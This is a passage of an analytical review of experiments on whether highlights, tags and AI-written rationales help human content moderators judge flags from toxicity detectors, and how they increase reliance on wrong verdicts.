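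The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers, most of whom said they knew little about AI. Each had to choose at least ten keywords. For each keyword, the system would report only comments that contained the word and that the model judged toxic. The researchers call this conditional delegation, because people hand decisions to the model only under conditions they have set. The workers could search real comments for a word, see how the model had judged them and decide whether to rely on the model for comments containing that word. They earned a bonus for each hundred toxic comments the system reported using their keywords and lost the same amount for each hundred harmless ones.

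One group of workers saw only the model's verdicts. A second group also saw highlights of the words on which the model had based each verdict, and a third saw the verdicts, the highlights and a list of the 15 words the model relied on most. The highlighted words alone determined the verdict, as in the detector that Carton, Mei and Resnick built. A fourth group never saw the model and wrote plain keyword rules, as AutoModerator users do.

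Half of the workers saw Wikipedia comments, the kind of text the model was trained on. The others saw Reddit comments, on which the model did much worse. Even when it flagged only the Reddit comments it was most confident about, two of every five flags were wrong.

On both sites, the workers' keywords had higher precision than the model alone. They also beat the plain keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. When the researchers measured the precision of each person's keywords as a set, Reddit workers who had the list of 15 words did worse than those who wrote plain rules or saw only the verdicts.

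The workers could have achieved the gain over the model without learning where it was reliable. Precision rises with the share of comments that are toxic, so a worker who knows nothing about the model can raise precision by choosing words that often appear in abuse. For example, a hypothetical model might catch 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If 10% of all comments are toxic, its precision is 64%. If 60% of the comments containing a certain slur are toxic, its precision on those comments is 96%, even though its error rates are the same.

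Choosing a word that makes no sense as a plain keyword rule would be a better sign that people know something about the model. On Wikipedia, "you" was such a word. A rule that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless, but the model was good at telling "you" in a personal attack from "you" in ordinary conversation, so "you" was a good choice there. However, people most often chose swear words and slurs.

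Lai and colleagues think the list of 15 words did harm on Reddit because people copied from it without checking how the model handled each word. Their example is a common swear word on the list that often appeared in harmless Reddit comments. That example is weaker than it looks, because the same share of workers, 58.6%, chose the word in the group with the list and in the group that saw only the verdicts. Across both sites, though, workers with the list chose more of the words on it. They also chose keywords faster than workers who saw only the verdicts, so the list would have seemed successful if speed had been the only measure.

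The workers' own ratings did not reveal the problem. They rated their trust in the model, their confidence in their keywords and their understanding of the model from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.63, and neither trust nor confidence differed significantly between Wikipedia and Reddit, even though the model was far less reliable on Reddit. Workers rated their understanding somewhat lower on Reddit, but that difference could have been chance. Highlights and the list also made no significant difference to how well workers thought they understood the model.

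This may be a little unfair to the workers, because each saw only one of the two sites and couldn't compare them, and nobody told them which verdicts were wrong. But a moderator whose platform buys a ready-made detector starts out in much the same position.

### Agreement is not understanding

In 2023, Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues tried a much fuller display in *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*. Their dashboard highlighted the words that counted for and against a verdict of hate speech, ranked the most influential ones, showed a gauge of the model's confidence and retrieved similar texts. Forty volunteers, 34 of them university students, acted as moderators in English or German. Some saw a person's labels, others the model's labels, others the model's labels after a person had revised them, and others the model's labels in the dashboard.

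Geleta and colleagues measured how often the volunteers agreed with the suggested label. For German texts, agreement was highest with the dashboard, at 76%. For English texts, agreement was highest for labels that a person had revised, also at 76%. The researchers took the German result as a sign that the explanations improved the volunteers' decisions.

Volunteers' agreement with the model can't show that they understood it, because the model was often wrong. In separate tests, it correctly identified whether a German text was hate speech only 68% of the time. If it did equally well on the texts in the study, volunteers who agreed with it 76% of the time must have accepted a wrong label for at least 8% of the texts. Someone who understood the model well would have disagreed with it more often, at least on the texts it got wrong.

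The groups were also too small to support firm conclusions. The paper says that each of the four groups had ten people per language, which would make 80 volunteers instead of 40. It also bases the confidence gauge on entropy and says that higher values mean greater certainty, but entropy normally rises as a model becomes less certain. This may only be a slip in the description. If the gauge really was reversed, the agreement figures would not show whether any volunteer noticed.

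### The missing tests of professional reviewers

The people in these studies were volunteer moderators, crowd workers and students. None of the three experiments tested employees or contractors who review flags for a large platform, or asked people to predict how a system would judge a post before they saw the result. The more recent prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues asked other language models, not human reviewers, for predictions. Direct tests of what professional reviewers know about the causes of flags seem to be very rare.

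Habit may be part of the explanation. Wright (2022), in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, observes that much of the research treats moderation as a series of decisions and judges the algorithms by their accuracy. Platforms have practical reasons to judge reviewers the same way, since they already record each verdict and how long it takes.

To the person whose post is under review, a reviewer's accuracy matters more than her understanding of the detector. But a reviewer who ignores the detector and reads every post carefully can be highly accurate while knowing nothing about how it works. Another may be just as accurate because she confirms whatever the detector flags and it is usually right. Their records would look alike until the detector began to fail, perhaps after an update or when sellers changed their wording.

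Professional reviewers might do better than the volunteers and crowd workers because they see far more flags and many specialise in one kind of violation. But they did not write the detectors, and engineers may change a model without telling them. Their queues may also mix flags from several systems, which makes it hard to learn how any one system behaves. A platform could test this with little effort by adding a few edited posts to reviewers' training and asking them to predict what the detector will do with each.

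## Whether explanations help reviewers judge flags

An explanation could help a reviewer judge a post even if she never learns what set off the detector. If the screen marks "20 left" in the tablets post, she may notice an offer she would otherwise have skimmed past, or confirm the flag a few seconds sooner. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes the main purpose of such explanations as helping reviewers make faster, more accurate and more consistent judgements. Researchers have been testing how explanations affect speed and accuracy since at least 2020, and the results depend a good deal on what the explanation looks like and who reads it.

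### Highlights from an unreliable model

*Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) is the hardest test of highlights because it deliberately used a bad model. The three researchers had built the detector two years earlier, and it classifies a comment only from the words it highlights. They ran it on 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. First, 108 crowd workers rated how toxic they thought the comments were. Another 480 workers then each saw 48 comments and guessed what share of the first group had called each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. This gave the task a right answer even though toxicity is a matter of opinion. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

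The researchers picked many comments that the model got wrong, so it chose the right quarter for only 37.5% of the comments in the test. If the model had judged better than people do, they could have raised their accuracy by agreeing with it more often, even without understanding it, which would have spoiled the test. Because the model did so poorly, an explanation could help only if it let people see when the model was wrong.

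Each worker saw one of six displays. Four of them covered every combination of the model's prediction and its highlights:

| Workers saw the comment and | Right quarter | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| the prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
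| both | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the unaided workers had the highest score. Workers who saw the model's prediction tended to follow it. Their answers matched the model's on 53.5% of comments, compared with 43.2% for unaided workers, and adding highlights barely changed the rate of agreement.

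Highlights changed the kind of mistakes workers made. Workers who saw highlights without a prediction missed more toxic comments and wrongly labeled fewer harmless ones as toxic, and both differences are significant. Carton and colleagues suspect that workers focused on the highlighted words and read the rest less carefully. The model also tended to highlight nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and workers were less likely to question a missing highlight than a visible one.

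Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what share of the flags in the queue are wrong. Suppose reviewers shifted by the same amounts on 1,000 flags. If 900 of the flags were wrong, highlights would prevent about 41 wrong confirmations but cause 8 more missed violations. If 900 were right, highlights would prevent only 5 wrong confirmations and cause 69 more misses.

The one clear benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing a prediction slowed workers by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to weigh it against their own view, and highlights removed that delay. But Carton and colleagues doubt that platforms should always want to remove it, because a reviewer who has to work out for herself why she disagrees with the model may be more thorough.

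The two remaining displays showed the prediction with other kinds of highlight. One marked only the most toxic passage. The other marked words that a separate, much simpler model associated with toxicity, regardless of context. Neither did significantly better or worse than the detector's own highlights. The result for the second display counts against the idea that highlights work by revealing the cause of a verdict, because those words came from a different model.

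### Tags that name the part of the rule

Carton and colleagues suggest that highlighting may fail because it does too little to connect the marked words with the verdict. A structured explanation makes this connection by labelling the marked phrases. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested structured explanations with 25 experienced professional reviewers at Snapchat.

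Each reviewer judged whether 2,400 English posts broke the platform's policy. Of these, 800 appeared alone, 800 with the policy paragraph they had supposedly broken, and 800 with tags on phrases in the post, such as "target", "protected characteristic" or "dehumanising comparison". The researchers varied the order of the three displays and rotated the posts between them, so an easy batch could not favour one display.

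The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of 18.14 seconds. The policy paragraph saved no time. The effect of the tags varied widely between reviewers. Only nine of the 25 became significantly faster, while thirteen showed no clear change and three slowed down. All three who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first. About half of the reviewers said that the posts were unlike their usual work, so they may have needed time to get used to them. That would have slightly reduced the measured time savings from the tags, because nine reviewers started with them and eight with each of the other displays.

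Neither kind of explanation changed reviewers' accuracy significantly. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 73.1% for the weakest reviewer to 92.1% for the strongest. But the correct answers came from a public dataset labelled by crowd workers, so a professional who applied the policy better than the crowd could be marked wrong. And since nine in ten of the posts broke the policy, a reviewer who confirmed every flag would have scored about 90%. More reassuringly, Calabrese and colleagues also checked the harmless posts and the posts with wrong explanations separately, and found no significant change there either.

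The researchers used tags that people had written, because the best available model for producing them scored only 53% on a measure that combines precision and recall. They thought that so many errors would make it impossible to tell how useful a correct tag is. They planted faults in a fifth of the explanations, half of them on harmless posts and half on real violations. For one harmless post, "Women like me are scum? Shut up", they removed the tag that marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult. They kept the tags that marked "Women" as the target and "are scum" as a dehumanising comparison. Both describe their words correctly, but without the third tag the post looks like an attack on women.

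After the experiment, 84% of the reviewers said they preferred the tags, and 60% had used them consistently. Only 8% had used the policy paragraphs consistently, and most had looked at those only when in doubt. The paragraphs probably saved no time because experienced reviewers already know the policy. The reviewers also said they still had to read the whole post for context. Asked what makes them unsure in their normal work, they named slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and missing cultural background, none of which a tag such as "target" explains.

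A later experiment with similar tags did find a large gain in accuracy. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people through a crowd-work site to judge about 63 texts each as hate speech or not. A model trained on tags from GPT-4o marked phrases in the text. Some participants saw intent tags, which name a type of hostility such as a threat or derogation. Others saw group tags, which mark the people mentioned, or the classifier's estimated probability that the text was hateful. Each of the three displays had a random version, and a seventh display showed only the text.

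| Display | Accuracy with real information | Accuracy with random information |
|---|---|---|
| Intent tags | 79% | 66% |
| Group tags | 68% | 64% |
| Model's probability | 71% | 67% |
| Text alone | 67% | (none) |

The random displays are the best part of the design. Marking words at random left people no more accurate than plain text did, so the gain can't have come from colour or from the feeling of having help. Participants also noticed the difference between real and random intent tags, rating them 3.81 and 2.69 out of 5 for usefulness. They were much worse at telling real probabilities from random ones, giving them 3.08 and 3.12 for confidence.

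Carvallo and colleagues write that intent tags allowed people to beat the classifier by 12.9%. That is a relative figure; the scores were 79% and 70%, nine percentage points apart. A more serious problem is that an intent tag nearly gives away the answer. Someone who sees the word "threat" on a phrase hardly needs to decide whether the text is hostile, so some of the 12-point gain over plain text may have come from this hint. The texts were also clearer than many in a real review queue, because the researchers kept only those on which at least four of five senior moderators agreed.

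Unlike the Snapchat reviewers, these participants were slower with intent tags, taking 33 seconds instead of 27. Random tags slowed them to 38 seconds, perhaps because they looked for a meaning that wasn't there. The Snapchat reviewers had 800 posts to get used to the tags and already knew the rules the tags referred to.

### Written rationales for veiled insults

Some posts are offensive because they rest on an unstated assumption about a group of people, so they contain no offensive phrase that software could mark. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, gave crowd workers short rationales that spelled out such assumptions. For a harmless post, the rationale explained why the post only looked hostile, for instance because the writer was swearing about the weather.

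The 454 workers judged the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic. The researchers chose the twenty hard posts from a text classifier's mistakes, keeping only those where at least two researchers agreed on the right answer. One set of workers had no help, a second saw only the name of the group the post was about, a third saw rationales by GPT-3.5, and a fourth saw rationales the researchers wrote.

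The researchers' rationales raised workers' accuracy by 4.7 percentage points overall, by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts, and by 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic. GPT-3.5's rationales raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points. An obvious reason is that GPT-3.5 was right about only six of those ten posts. It described one veiled insult as harmless, and only 39.8% of workers who read that rationale judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no help.

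The expert gain is smaller than it sounds. Those rationales were all correct and more or less revealed the answer, so a worker who always followed them would have scored 100%, but workers scored 64.1% on the subtly toxic posts. Many may have read the rationale and disagreed with it, although the scoring partly explains the result. Workers could allow a post, show it with a warning, moderate it or block it, and the researchers counted a warning as "not toxic". Someone who agreed that a post was mildly prejudiced and put a warning on it was therefore marked wrong.

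Ten posts is also a very small sample, however many people judge them. GPT-3.5's 60% would have been 70% if it had got one more post right, and a different ten could have changed the comparison. The gains apply to harder posts like these, since workers given either kind of rationale already scored 97% or 98% on the easy ones.

Unaided workers took a median of 10.6 seconds per post, and every other group took about four seconds longer. Reading can't account for the delay, because even the group that saw only one or two extra words was slower. Zhang and colleagues believe the extra words made people stop and think. But these workers were no more accurate, and more of them found the work mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% of those who saw full rationales).

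The workers' impressions poorly reflected the quality of the rationales. Among workers given expert rationales, 78.1% said the rationales had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes. Among those given GPT-3.5's rationales, 77.1% said the same, although GPT-3.5 was wrong about four of the ten subtly toxic posts.

### Two pilots in a live queue at Google

Google has tried highlights on real moderation work. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) describe a queue of English-language content that users had reported under more than 20 policies. Roughly 90% of these reports were wrong. The researchers had PaLM 2, then Google's main language model, judge each item and list the keywords behind its verdict. The review tool then highlighted those keywords.

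Reviewers who had opted in worked with the highlights for two weeks. Their recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks, and their precision was 11 points higher. They took about as long as before. Each period covered over 500 items.

These are large gains, and they differ from what Carton and colleagues found. In their experiment, highlights made people more reluctant to call a comment toxic, which reduced false positives but increased false negatives. Greater reluctance can't explain Google's result, because reviewers who simply confirm fewer items will normally find fewer violations. If both measures rose, either the reviewers got better at telling violations from harmless posts or the items became easier to judge.

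The design can't rule out the second possibility. No group of reviewers worked without highlights during the same two weeks, so a change in what users reported, new guidance from managers or practice could have contributed. The reviewers had volunteered and knew which tool they were trying, which may have made them more careful than usual. Thomas and colleagues do not say how many reviewers took part or how accurate they were initially. The pilot is good evidence that highlights can fit into real review work without slowing it down, but weaker evidence of how much they improve it.

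The highlights were also based on different rules from the ones the reviewers had to apply. PaLM 2 became less accurate with long policies, so the researchers shortened them and made them deliberately broad. In their example, a rule against dehumanising or stereotyping people because of their race could become a rule against talking about a person's race. A reviewer could therefore use a highlighted word to see where to look, but she still had to decide whether the passage broke the real policy.

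The second pilot tested whether the model could remove harmless items before reviewers saw them, and involved no explanations. For 30 days, the model ran in the background on a sample of 2,700 items while reviewers worked as usual. At a setting that kept 95.1% of the violations, it would have removed 41.5% of the items.

If 10% of the sample were violations, as in the queue as a whole, the model would have removed about 1,120 items, including about 46% of the harmless items and 13 of the 270 violations. The share of violations among the remaining items would have risen from 10% to about 16%. This would usefully reduce reviewers' work, but about five in six of the items they saw would still be harmless. The model also did far worse than the filters in the researchers' simulations, which had separate instructions for each policy and removed 85% to 99% of harmless comments while keeping about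 95% of violations.

### Why the results differ

The studies of explanations disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they gave different help to different people:

| Study and explanation | People | Explanations or predictions that were right | Change in accuracy | Change in time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues, highlights with prediction | Crowd workers | 37.5% | None that was significant | Almost none |
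| Calabrese and colleagues, human-made tags | Professionals | 80% | None that was significant | 1.3 seconds less |
| Zhang and colleagues, expert rationales | Crowd workers | 100% | Up 4.7 points | About 4 seconds more |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rationales | Crowd workers | 83% | Up 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts | About 4 seconds more |
| Carvallo and colleagues, intent tags | Crowd workers | – | Up 12 points | 6 seconds more |
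| Thomas and colleagues, highlighted keywords | Professionals who opted in | – | Recall up 9 points, precision up 11 | None that was significant |

How much an explanation helps depends largely on why a post is hard to judge. In the Wikipedia experiment, anyone could see the rude words, but reviewers had to guess how many other people would object to them, and marking the words didn't help with that guess. A reader may miss a veiled insult, so a sentence that states it can tell her something new. At Google, reviewers had to keep more than 20 policies in mind, so a highlight may have helped them notice a passage that fell under a policy they weren't thinking of, though the pilot did not test this.

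The quality of the system matters just as much. Carton and colleagues designed their experiment so that moving towards the model's view was more likely to lower workers' accuracy than raise it. With a better model, the same workers could have become more accurate just by following it. To show that an explanation helped, experimenters therefore have to separate its effect from that of the verdict, and only the Wikipedia experiment did so fully. Zhang and colleagues had no group that saw the verdict without an explanation. Carvallo and colleagues came closer because they had a group that saw only the model's probability. That group reached 71%, compared with 79% with intent tags.

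Professionals also already know the policy, so a label that teaches a crowd worker what counts as derogation may only save a professional a second of reading. Crowd workers can learn more from the label but take longer to absorb it. Experienced staff therefore shouldn't be expected to match the 12-point gain found on a crowd-work site, though the Snapchat result doesn't show that tags never improve accuracy. New recruits might behave more like the crowd workers, but none of these studies tested them.

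Another limit is that all of these experiments used English text. *X-MuTeST* (2026) reports that in languages with few training resources, the words a machine marks as the reason for a verdict often don't match the ones people mark. In its Hindi example, the human annotator marked expressions for taking offence and for barking, which sound mild in literal translation but are very insulting in context. Reviewers working in Hindi may get worse highlights than those in any of the English studies.

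### Better verdicts without the cause

None of these gains shows that reviewers learned what caused a flag. Human annotators supplied the Snapchat tags, so there was no detector behind them for reviewers to understand. The expert rationales, which helped more than GPT-3.5's, also came from people rather than a detector. In the study of intent tags, one model produced the tags and another produced the verdicts used for comparison. At Google, the keywords came from the model that had judged the item, but nobody asked the reviewers to predict what it would flag next.

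The successful explanations gave all or part of the reason a post might break a rule: whom it attacks, what it implies, or which words might be violations. Some systems are now designed to give such reasons. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the researchers told the models to name the rule in the policy's language and not to describe their reasoning. A rationale written this way may greatly help a reviewer judge the post, but the reviewer still doesn't learn what triggered the detector.

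### What current models change

Most of the systems in these experiments are now retired or outdated. The Wikipedia comments that Carton and colleagues used were first published alongside Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that many platforms adopted, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of that service as part of a broader move to language models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are several generations old. A current model would probably explain more than six of the ten veiled insults correctly, so its rationales should be closer in value to the expert ones. The results with human-written explanations remain more relevant because they show what correct explanations can do, regardless of which model writes them.

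*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as moderators and found that all of them were overconfident. Of two models it compared, one flagged too many harmless items and the other missed too many harmful ones. The Wikipedia result is a concern for any platform that adds highlights to the second model, because highlights there also pushed people towards missing harmful items.

No published experiment from 2026 appears to repeat the Snapchat or veiled-insult studies with professional reviewers and a current model. In the nearest study, *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 members of the public in Germany report illegal posts on an imitation social network. Each participant saw twelve posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the legal provision that an illegal post broke and explain the choice in writing. A third had no AI help,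 a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each assisted participant, the researchers made the help correct on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

| Accuracy in choosing the provision | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

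The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the one in the second could not. If we take both at face value, the better display depends on how often the AI is wrong. If its error rate is e, accuracy is 0.867 × (1 − e) + 0.46 × e with the single suggestion and 0.82 × (1 − e) + 0.74 × e with the arguments. People therefore do slightly better with the single suggestion when e is below about 14%, and better with the arguments when it is above that. Decisions also took longer with the arguments, with a median of 236 seconds instead of 204 when the AI was right. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two assisted groups, so their tests do not show whether either kind of help was better than none.

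Two trained coders scored the written reasons from all three groups for how well they covered the elements of the law, how deeply they reasoned, whether they considered proportionality, and their overall quality. None of the scores differed reliably between the groups, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make people's reasons worse. The reporting form required everyone to mark the elements of the offence and the evidence for them, which may have raised the quality of the reasons to a similar level in all three groups. People who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision far more often when the AI was wrong, but they explained their choice no better than people who had no AI help.

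## How a flag and its rationale sway the reviewer

When the reviewer confirms the flag on the tablets, her agreement with the detector doesn't show whether the flag influenced her. She relied on the detector if she would have left the post up without the flag; otherwise, she only agreed with it.

Trust is an expectation that the detector is usually right, and reliance is acting on its verdicts. A reviewer can trust a detector and still check every flag, or distrust it and confirm its flags anyway because she is short of time. Reliance is appropriate when a reviewer accepts the detector's correct verdicts and rejects its wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong verdict, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one because a machine produced it.

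Agreement is the easiest of these to count, and platforms can track it as a confirmation rate, the share of flags that reviewers confirm. The rate would be 90% if 90% of the flags were right and reviewers made no mistakes, but also if only half of the flags were right and reviewers confirmed 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. A platform therefore can't tell from this rate alone whether it has a good detector and good reviewers or neither.

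### Telling right flags from wrong ones

To find out which situation it is in, a platform has to give reviewers some flags for which it already knows the right verdict. It can then record what share of the correct flags and what share of the wrong flags each reviewer confirms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, combines the two shares into one measure of how well the reviewer tells correct flags from wrong ones.

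The theory assumes that every post leaves the reviewer with an impression of how bad it is. Violations make a stronger impression on average than harmless posts, but the two ranges overlap. She confirms a flag if the impression is above some cut-off. If she lowers the cut-off, she confirms more flags of both kinds without getting any better at distinguishing them. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two average impressions, measured in standard deviations:

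d′ = z(share of correct flags confirmed) − z(share of wrong flags confirmed).

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.95) is 1.64, because 95% of the curve lies below a point 1.64 standard deviations above the middle.

A hypothetical reviewer confirms 95% of correct flags and 60% of wrong ones, which gives her a d′ of 1.39 (1.64 − 0.25). When the platform adds a written rationale to each flag, she confirms 98% of the correct flags and 75% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.38 (2.05 − 0.67). She now agrees with the detector more often but is no better at telling its correct flags from its wrong ones.

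Whether she gets more verdicts right depends on the queue. For 1,000 flags, the results are:

| Correct flags in the queue | Confirmed without rationales | Confirmed with rationales | Right verdicts without rationales | Right verdicts with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 915 | 957 | 895 | 907 |
| 500 | 775 | 865 | 675 | 615 |
| 80 | 628 | 768 | 444 | 308 |

With rationales, the reviewer gets twelve more verdicts right in the first queue because she agrees more often with a detector that is nearly always right, not because her judgement has improved. Agreeing more often in this way raises her accuracy when more than about 83% of the flags are correct and lowers it otherwise. In every queue, she confirms 75 of each 100 false alarms with rationales, up from 60 without them.

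To tell 60% from 75% reliably, a platform would need verdicts on about 150 wrong flags with rationales and 150 without. The formula also assumes that impressions vary as much for violations as for harmless posts, which may not be true. Still, even a rough estimate of the two shares is more informative than the confirmation rate.

### Convincing reasons for the wrong verdict

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested the effect of model-written explanations that support the wrong label. They took 100 tweets that three earlier annotators had each labelled hateful or normal, and used GPT-3 to generate one explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, so one of the two always contradicted the majority label. GPT-3 wrote a short version of each explanation and a longer, step-by-step one.

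The researchers recruited 2,400 crowd workers to rate how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others also saw an explanation for one side or both. The last column of the table, the difference between the two averages, was added for this report.

| Workers read | Normal tweets | Hateful tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
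| Short reason why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| Step-by-step reason why it is hateful | 3.25 | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| Short reasons for both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Step-by-step reasons for both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |

A flag usually comes with a reason for removing the post, so the second and third rows are closest to what a reviewer would see. The short reasons made normal tweets look worse but didn't change how hateful ones looked, so workers separated the two kinds less well than with no explanation. The step-by-step reasons had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that defending a wrong verdict at length forced GPT-3 into convoluted arguments, which readers found unsound. If they are right, a one-sentence rationale is the more dangerous kind. But current models produce much better arguments than GPT-3, so readers may no longer spot the flaws as easily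 when a model defends a wrong verdict at length.

A rationale can also sway people who find it unconvincing. Workers rated the persuasiveness of short reasons for calling hateful tweets harmless at only 2.33 out of 5, yet those reasons lowered the tweets' average hatefulness score from 3.96 to 3.57. A platform therefore can't measure how much its rationales sway reviewers by asking them whether the rationales are convincing.

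Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a tweet counted as misclassified if the majority label from three workers who read an explanation differed from the majority label from three who did not. Two groups of three will sometimes disagree about a borderline tweet even without explanations, and the study had no second unaided group to show how often. The unaided workers also gave the normal tweets an average score of 3.16, slightly on the hateful side of the scale, so their labels are a doubtful benchmark. The shifts in average scores are better evidence, and they fit the finding by Zhang and colleagues that crowd workers did worse on a veiled insult after reading GPT-3.5's faulty explanation of it.

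### More compliance without better decisions

In Wang's study, each one-sided explanation also included a verdict, so some of the persuasive effect may have come from the verdict itself. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects, separated the two. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people make 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions on 48 entries to a health equity competition. The screeners made some decisions without help, some with GPT-4's recommendation, and some with both the recommendation and a written rationale. A recommendation to fail an entry works much like a flag.

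Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with GPT-4, according to the working paper's abstract, reproduced on the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025). The conference version gives the figure as "19%", which could mean a much smaller shift. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, puts agreement with GPT-4 at 54% for unaided screeners and roughly 75% for both assisted groups. If these figures are correct, the increase must be in percentage points, because a 19% rise from 54% would reach only about 64%.

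Most of the shift therefore came from the recommendation alone, though the rationale mattered for some kinds of decision. In an earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane and colleagues separated GPT-4's recommendations based on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts, from those based on subjective ones. Screeners who saw GPT-4's reasons followed its recommendations 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, with no significant difference on objective ones. In moderation, a rationale might similarly sway a reviewer more on whether a joke demeans someone than on whether a caption states a price.

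The researchers judged the decisions against an expert panel's assessments. In the 2025 version, screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations than without them, and adding rationales gave no further improvement. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 version, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but the same recommendations with rationales did not. The journalist Heather Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's finding that rationales led screeners to reject substantially more good entries. The equivalent on a moderation platform would be removing more harmless posts.

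The two versions differ on whether people with rationales do better than people alone, but in both, people given rationales complied more than those given only a recommendation and made no better decisions. According to the website ScienceToStartup, a May 2026 paper by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues similarly found that written explanations from language models increased reliance even when the AI was wrong, and did not improve accuracy.

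In the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and colleagues tracked mouse clicks and found that screeners who looked more closely at GPT-4's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, especially when they had a rationale. This is some evidence in favor of rationales, since a written reason gives a careful reader something to check. But the screeners chose how closely to look, and those who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more while looking for grounds to overrule it.

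### Labels without reasons

A system can sway people considerably without giving reasons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses fixed in advance, on 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and chose any of 20 labels that applied, such as distrust of vaccines. Five workers judged each quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels that GPT-4 suggested.

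Without help, a majority of the five workers applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, a majority applied 81% to 87% of them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. When the screen highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five workers applied 38% of them, compared with 8% when they worked without help.

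Not all of this is over-reliance, because the workers often disagreed about the right labels, and someone choosing from a list of 20 may overlook one that applies. But the effect on individual labels could be large. Majorities of unaided workers found only 4 quotes in which a speaker based vaccine decisions on data, while majorities of those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions reported more confidence and understanding than unaided workers, but did no better on two test questions mixed into the task. They also took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 for unaided workers, perhaps partly because they had to rate the suggestions as well.

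The most worrying result for a platform is that a detector can appear more accurate when it is judged by reviewers who have seen its output. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A platform that estimates precision from the verdicts of reviewers who have seen the flag could overestimate it in the same way.

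The error can then carry over into the next detector. *Innovating with Generative AI* points out that a model trained on a panel's past decisions inherits the panel's biases. If reviewers have been deferring to the old detector, their verdicts will contain its mistakes, and a new model trained on those verdicts will learn to repeat the mistakes.

### Whether professionals defer less

Most participants in these experiments had no stake in the outcome, and crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this explains much of the evidence for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own judgement.

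Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies that found automation bias with four that did not, all of which had experts do tasks from their own field. Of the studies that found it, five used crowd workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts unfamiliar work. Three others gave experts tasks from their own field and found much weaker evidence of bias. (Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found the bias, although these add up to ten.) The Snapchat experiment by Calabrese and colleagues fits this pattern, since its professional reviewers stayed about as accurate when a fifth of the explanations were faulty.

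The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed as well as the people. In many of the studies that found automation bias, participants had to make predictions, which is harder than judging something already on the screen.

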